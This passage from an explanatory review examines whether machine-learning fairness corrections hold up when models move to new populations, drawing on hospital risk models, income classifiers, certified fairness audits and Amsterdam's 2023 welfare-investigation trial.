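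*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found less stability over a longer period. The researchers trained models on 2013 operations at hospitals for US veterans to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and checked them every quarter until 2023 on 1.57 million later operations. Gaps in performance between men and women and between Black and White patients changed over time on several measures.

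Davis and colleagues also recalibrated a second set of models whenever their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. This sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps. The mixed result makes sense because each update applied the same correction to everyone's predicted risk. If a model had come to overestimate risk for women and underestimate it for men, a single correction could not fix both errors.

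### Whether accuracy improves

The comparison over time by Ding and colleagues is also one of the few direct tests of whether a constraint helps accuracy after a real shift. The constrained classifiers started with lower accuracy than the unconstrained one and lost about the same amount between 2014 and 2018, whereas a smaller loss would be expected if the constraint helped.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state. The table shows accuracy and the difference in acceptance rates between White and Black people, in percentage points. The second method, LFR, changes the data before training so that they reveal less about race.

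| Method | National: accuracy | National: difference | By state: accuracy | By state: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Adjusted cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Fitting the model to each state raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points, while the fairness methods lowered it by 2.5 to 3.4. Neither result contradicts the recovery theorems. The groups' true rates differ, so demographic parity excludes the best classifier. The income labels come from a careful official survey and have no obvious fault for demographic parity to correct.

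Yang and colleagues' X-ray networks provide indirect evidence. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, and the correlation was strong in every setting. A method that lowers AUROC in Boston would therefore probably lower it elsewhere too. But this is a pattern across thousands of networks, and a particular constraint could be an exception.

An alternative is to train on data from more places. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. They repeated this across 12 US hospitals. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy for White and Black patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding data from hospitals that had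 more patients from a given group, or whose patients resembled those at the first hospital, did not reliably help that group.

Changes in accuracy for minority groups closely followed the difference between the share of the group that the model predicted to be positive and the share that actually was. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model predicts a positive outcome for 30% of a group and only 20% have one, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining additional data with recalibration.

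### A trial in Amsterdam

Field trials of models corrected for fairness are rare. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and aggregate results for a trial that Amsterdam ran in 2023. The city had built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, using 15 facts about each applicant and the outcomes of past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

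Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Engineers then gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. On the same trial data, this nearly eliminated the difference, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city listed equal treatment as an advantage of the approach in the Dutch government's register of algorithms and cited its own bias analysis.

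From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and these were barely more likely to find a problem than those under the old manual process. The city abandoned the project that November.

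More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all recipients. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off could have corrected the excess investigations, but that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. In the trial, reweighting did not ensure fairness or good performance on new applications, but the trial can't establish that reweighting caused the poor performance.

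### Guarantees for a new population

Since testing a model only where it was developed is an unreliable guide to its fairness elsewhere, some researchers try to prove that it will stay fair under any population change of limited size. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) measure the size of a change by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. Their audit calculates the largest fairness gap that any population within a chosen distance could have. An algorithm measures how far each person is from the classifier's cut-off, then allocates the permitted movement to the people whose changed decisions would add most to the gap.

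The experiments use a distance of 0.01, which limits the average squared movement to 0.0001 in the version tested. Everyone's features could move by 0.01 units, or one person in 10,000 could move by a whole unit. The practical significance of these movements depends on how the engineer scales the features.

A simpler bound, for the case in which each person may move by at most the chosen distance, shows why small groups are hard to protect. For demographic parity,

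worst possible gap ≤ measured gap + (share of people within that distance of the cut-off) / (smaller group's share).

If 1% of people are that close to the cut-off and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the bound is 20 points above the measured gap.

The audit assumes that the labels are right and that the share of people in each combination of group and label stays the same. The move from the United States to Colombia changed patients' ages and the frequency of diseases, so it would fall outside the guarantee no matter what distance the engineer chose. Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on samples of 1,000 loan records, and its worst-case figure usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as it should. But the samples came from that dataset, so the test covers chance variation between samples, not a move to a new population. The audit also does not guarantee accuracy,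 since a classifier that rejects everybody has no gap in any population and would pass.

Taturyan and colleagues define fairness as stability when the group mix changes, which is the change this audit excludes. Their method trains 30 classifiers on data reweighted to different group mixes, then combines them so that the overall acceptance rate stays close to a chosen level for every mix in a range. The guarantee holds if the data within each group stay the same.

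The method was trained on income records from California and tested on 11 other states. Its acceptance rate stayed closer to the chosen level than those of the other methods, but still varied because the states differ in more than their racial make-up. Its accuracy was generally similar or higher. The theorem on accuracy covers only the training population, and it bounds the average risk of the component classifiers, which can be higher than the risk of the combined classifier.

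A steady acceptance rate can also be the wrong goal. If 45% of people in one state and 30% in another have high incomes, a classifier that accepts 37.5% of people in both must misclassify at least 7.5% of people in each state.

### Labels in the new place

Measurements of accuracy and error rates at a new site depend on that site's labels, which may also be faulty. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) moved classifiers between two large X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues also used, and notes that the collections' labels came from separate procedures. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy or fairness in such a move may therefore come from differences in labelling.

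Wrong labels in one group distort the measured gap between groups at a new site, just as they do in training. If a classifier detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in every group, but a fifth of the patients recorded as sick in one group are actually healthy, it will appear to detect only 66% of sick patients in that group. Wrong labels could also hide a real gap.

The same problem affects Amsterdam's trial, where the city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. If investigators were stricter with one group, the model's wrong flags for that group would have looked like correct ones. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but acceptance rates don't show whether the decisions were right.

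To test whether a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate at a new site, researchers would have to run the model there with and without the constraint, and compare both sets of predictions with an outcome that is hard to record wrongly. Death within 30 days of an operation would be a good outcome to use. Davis and colleagues' models predict it, but none of them had a fairness constraint.
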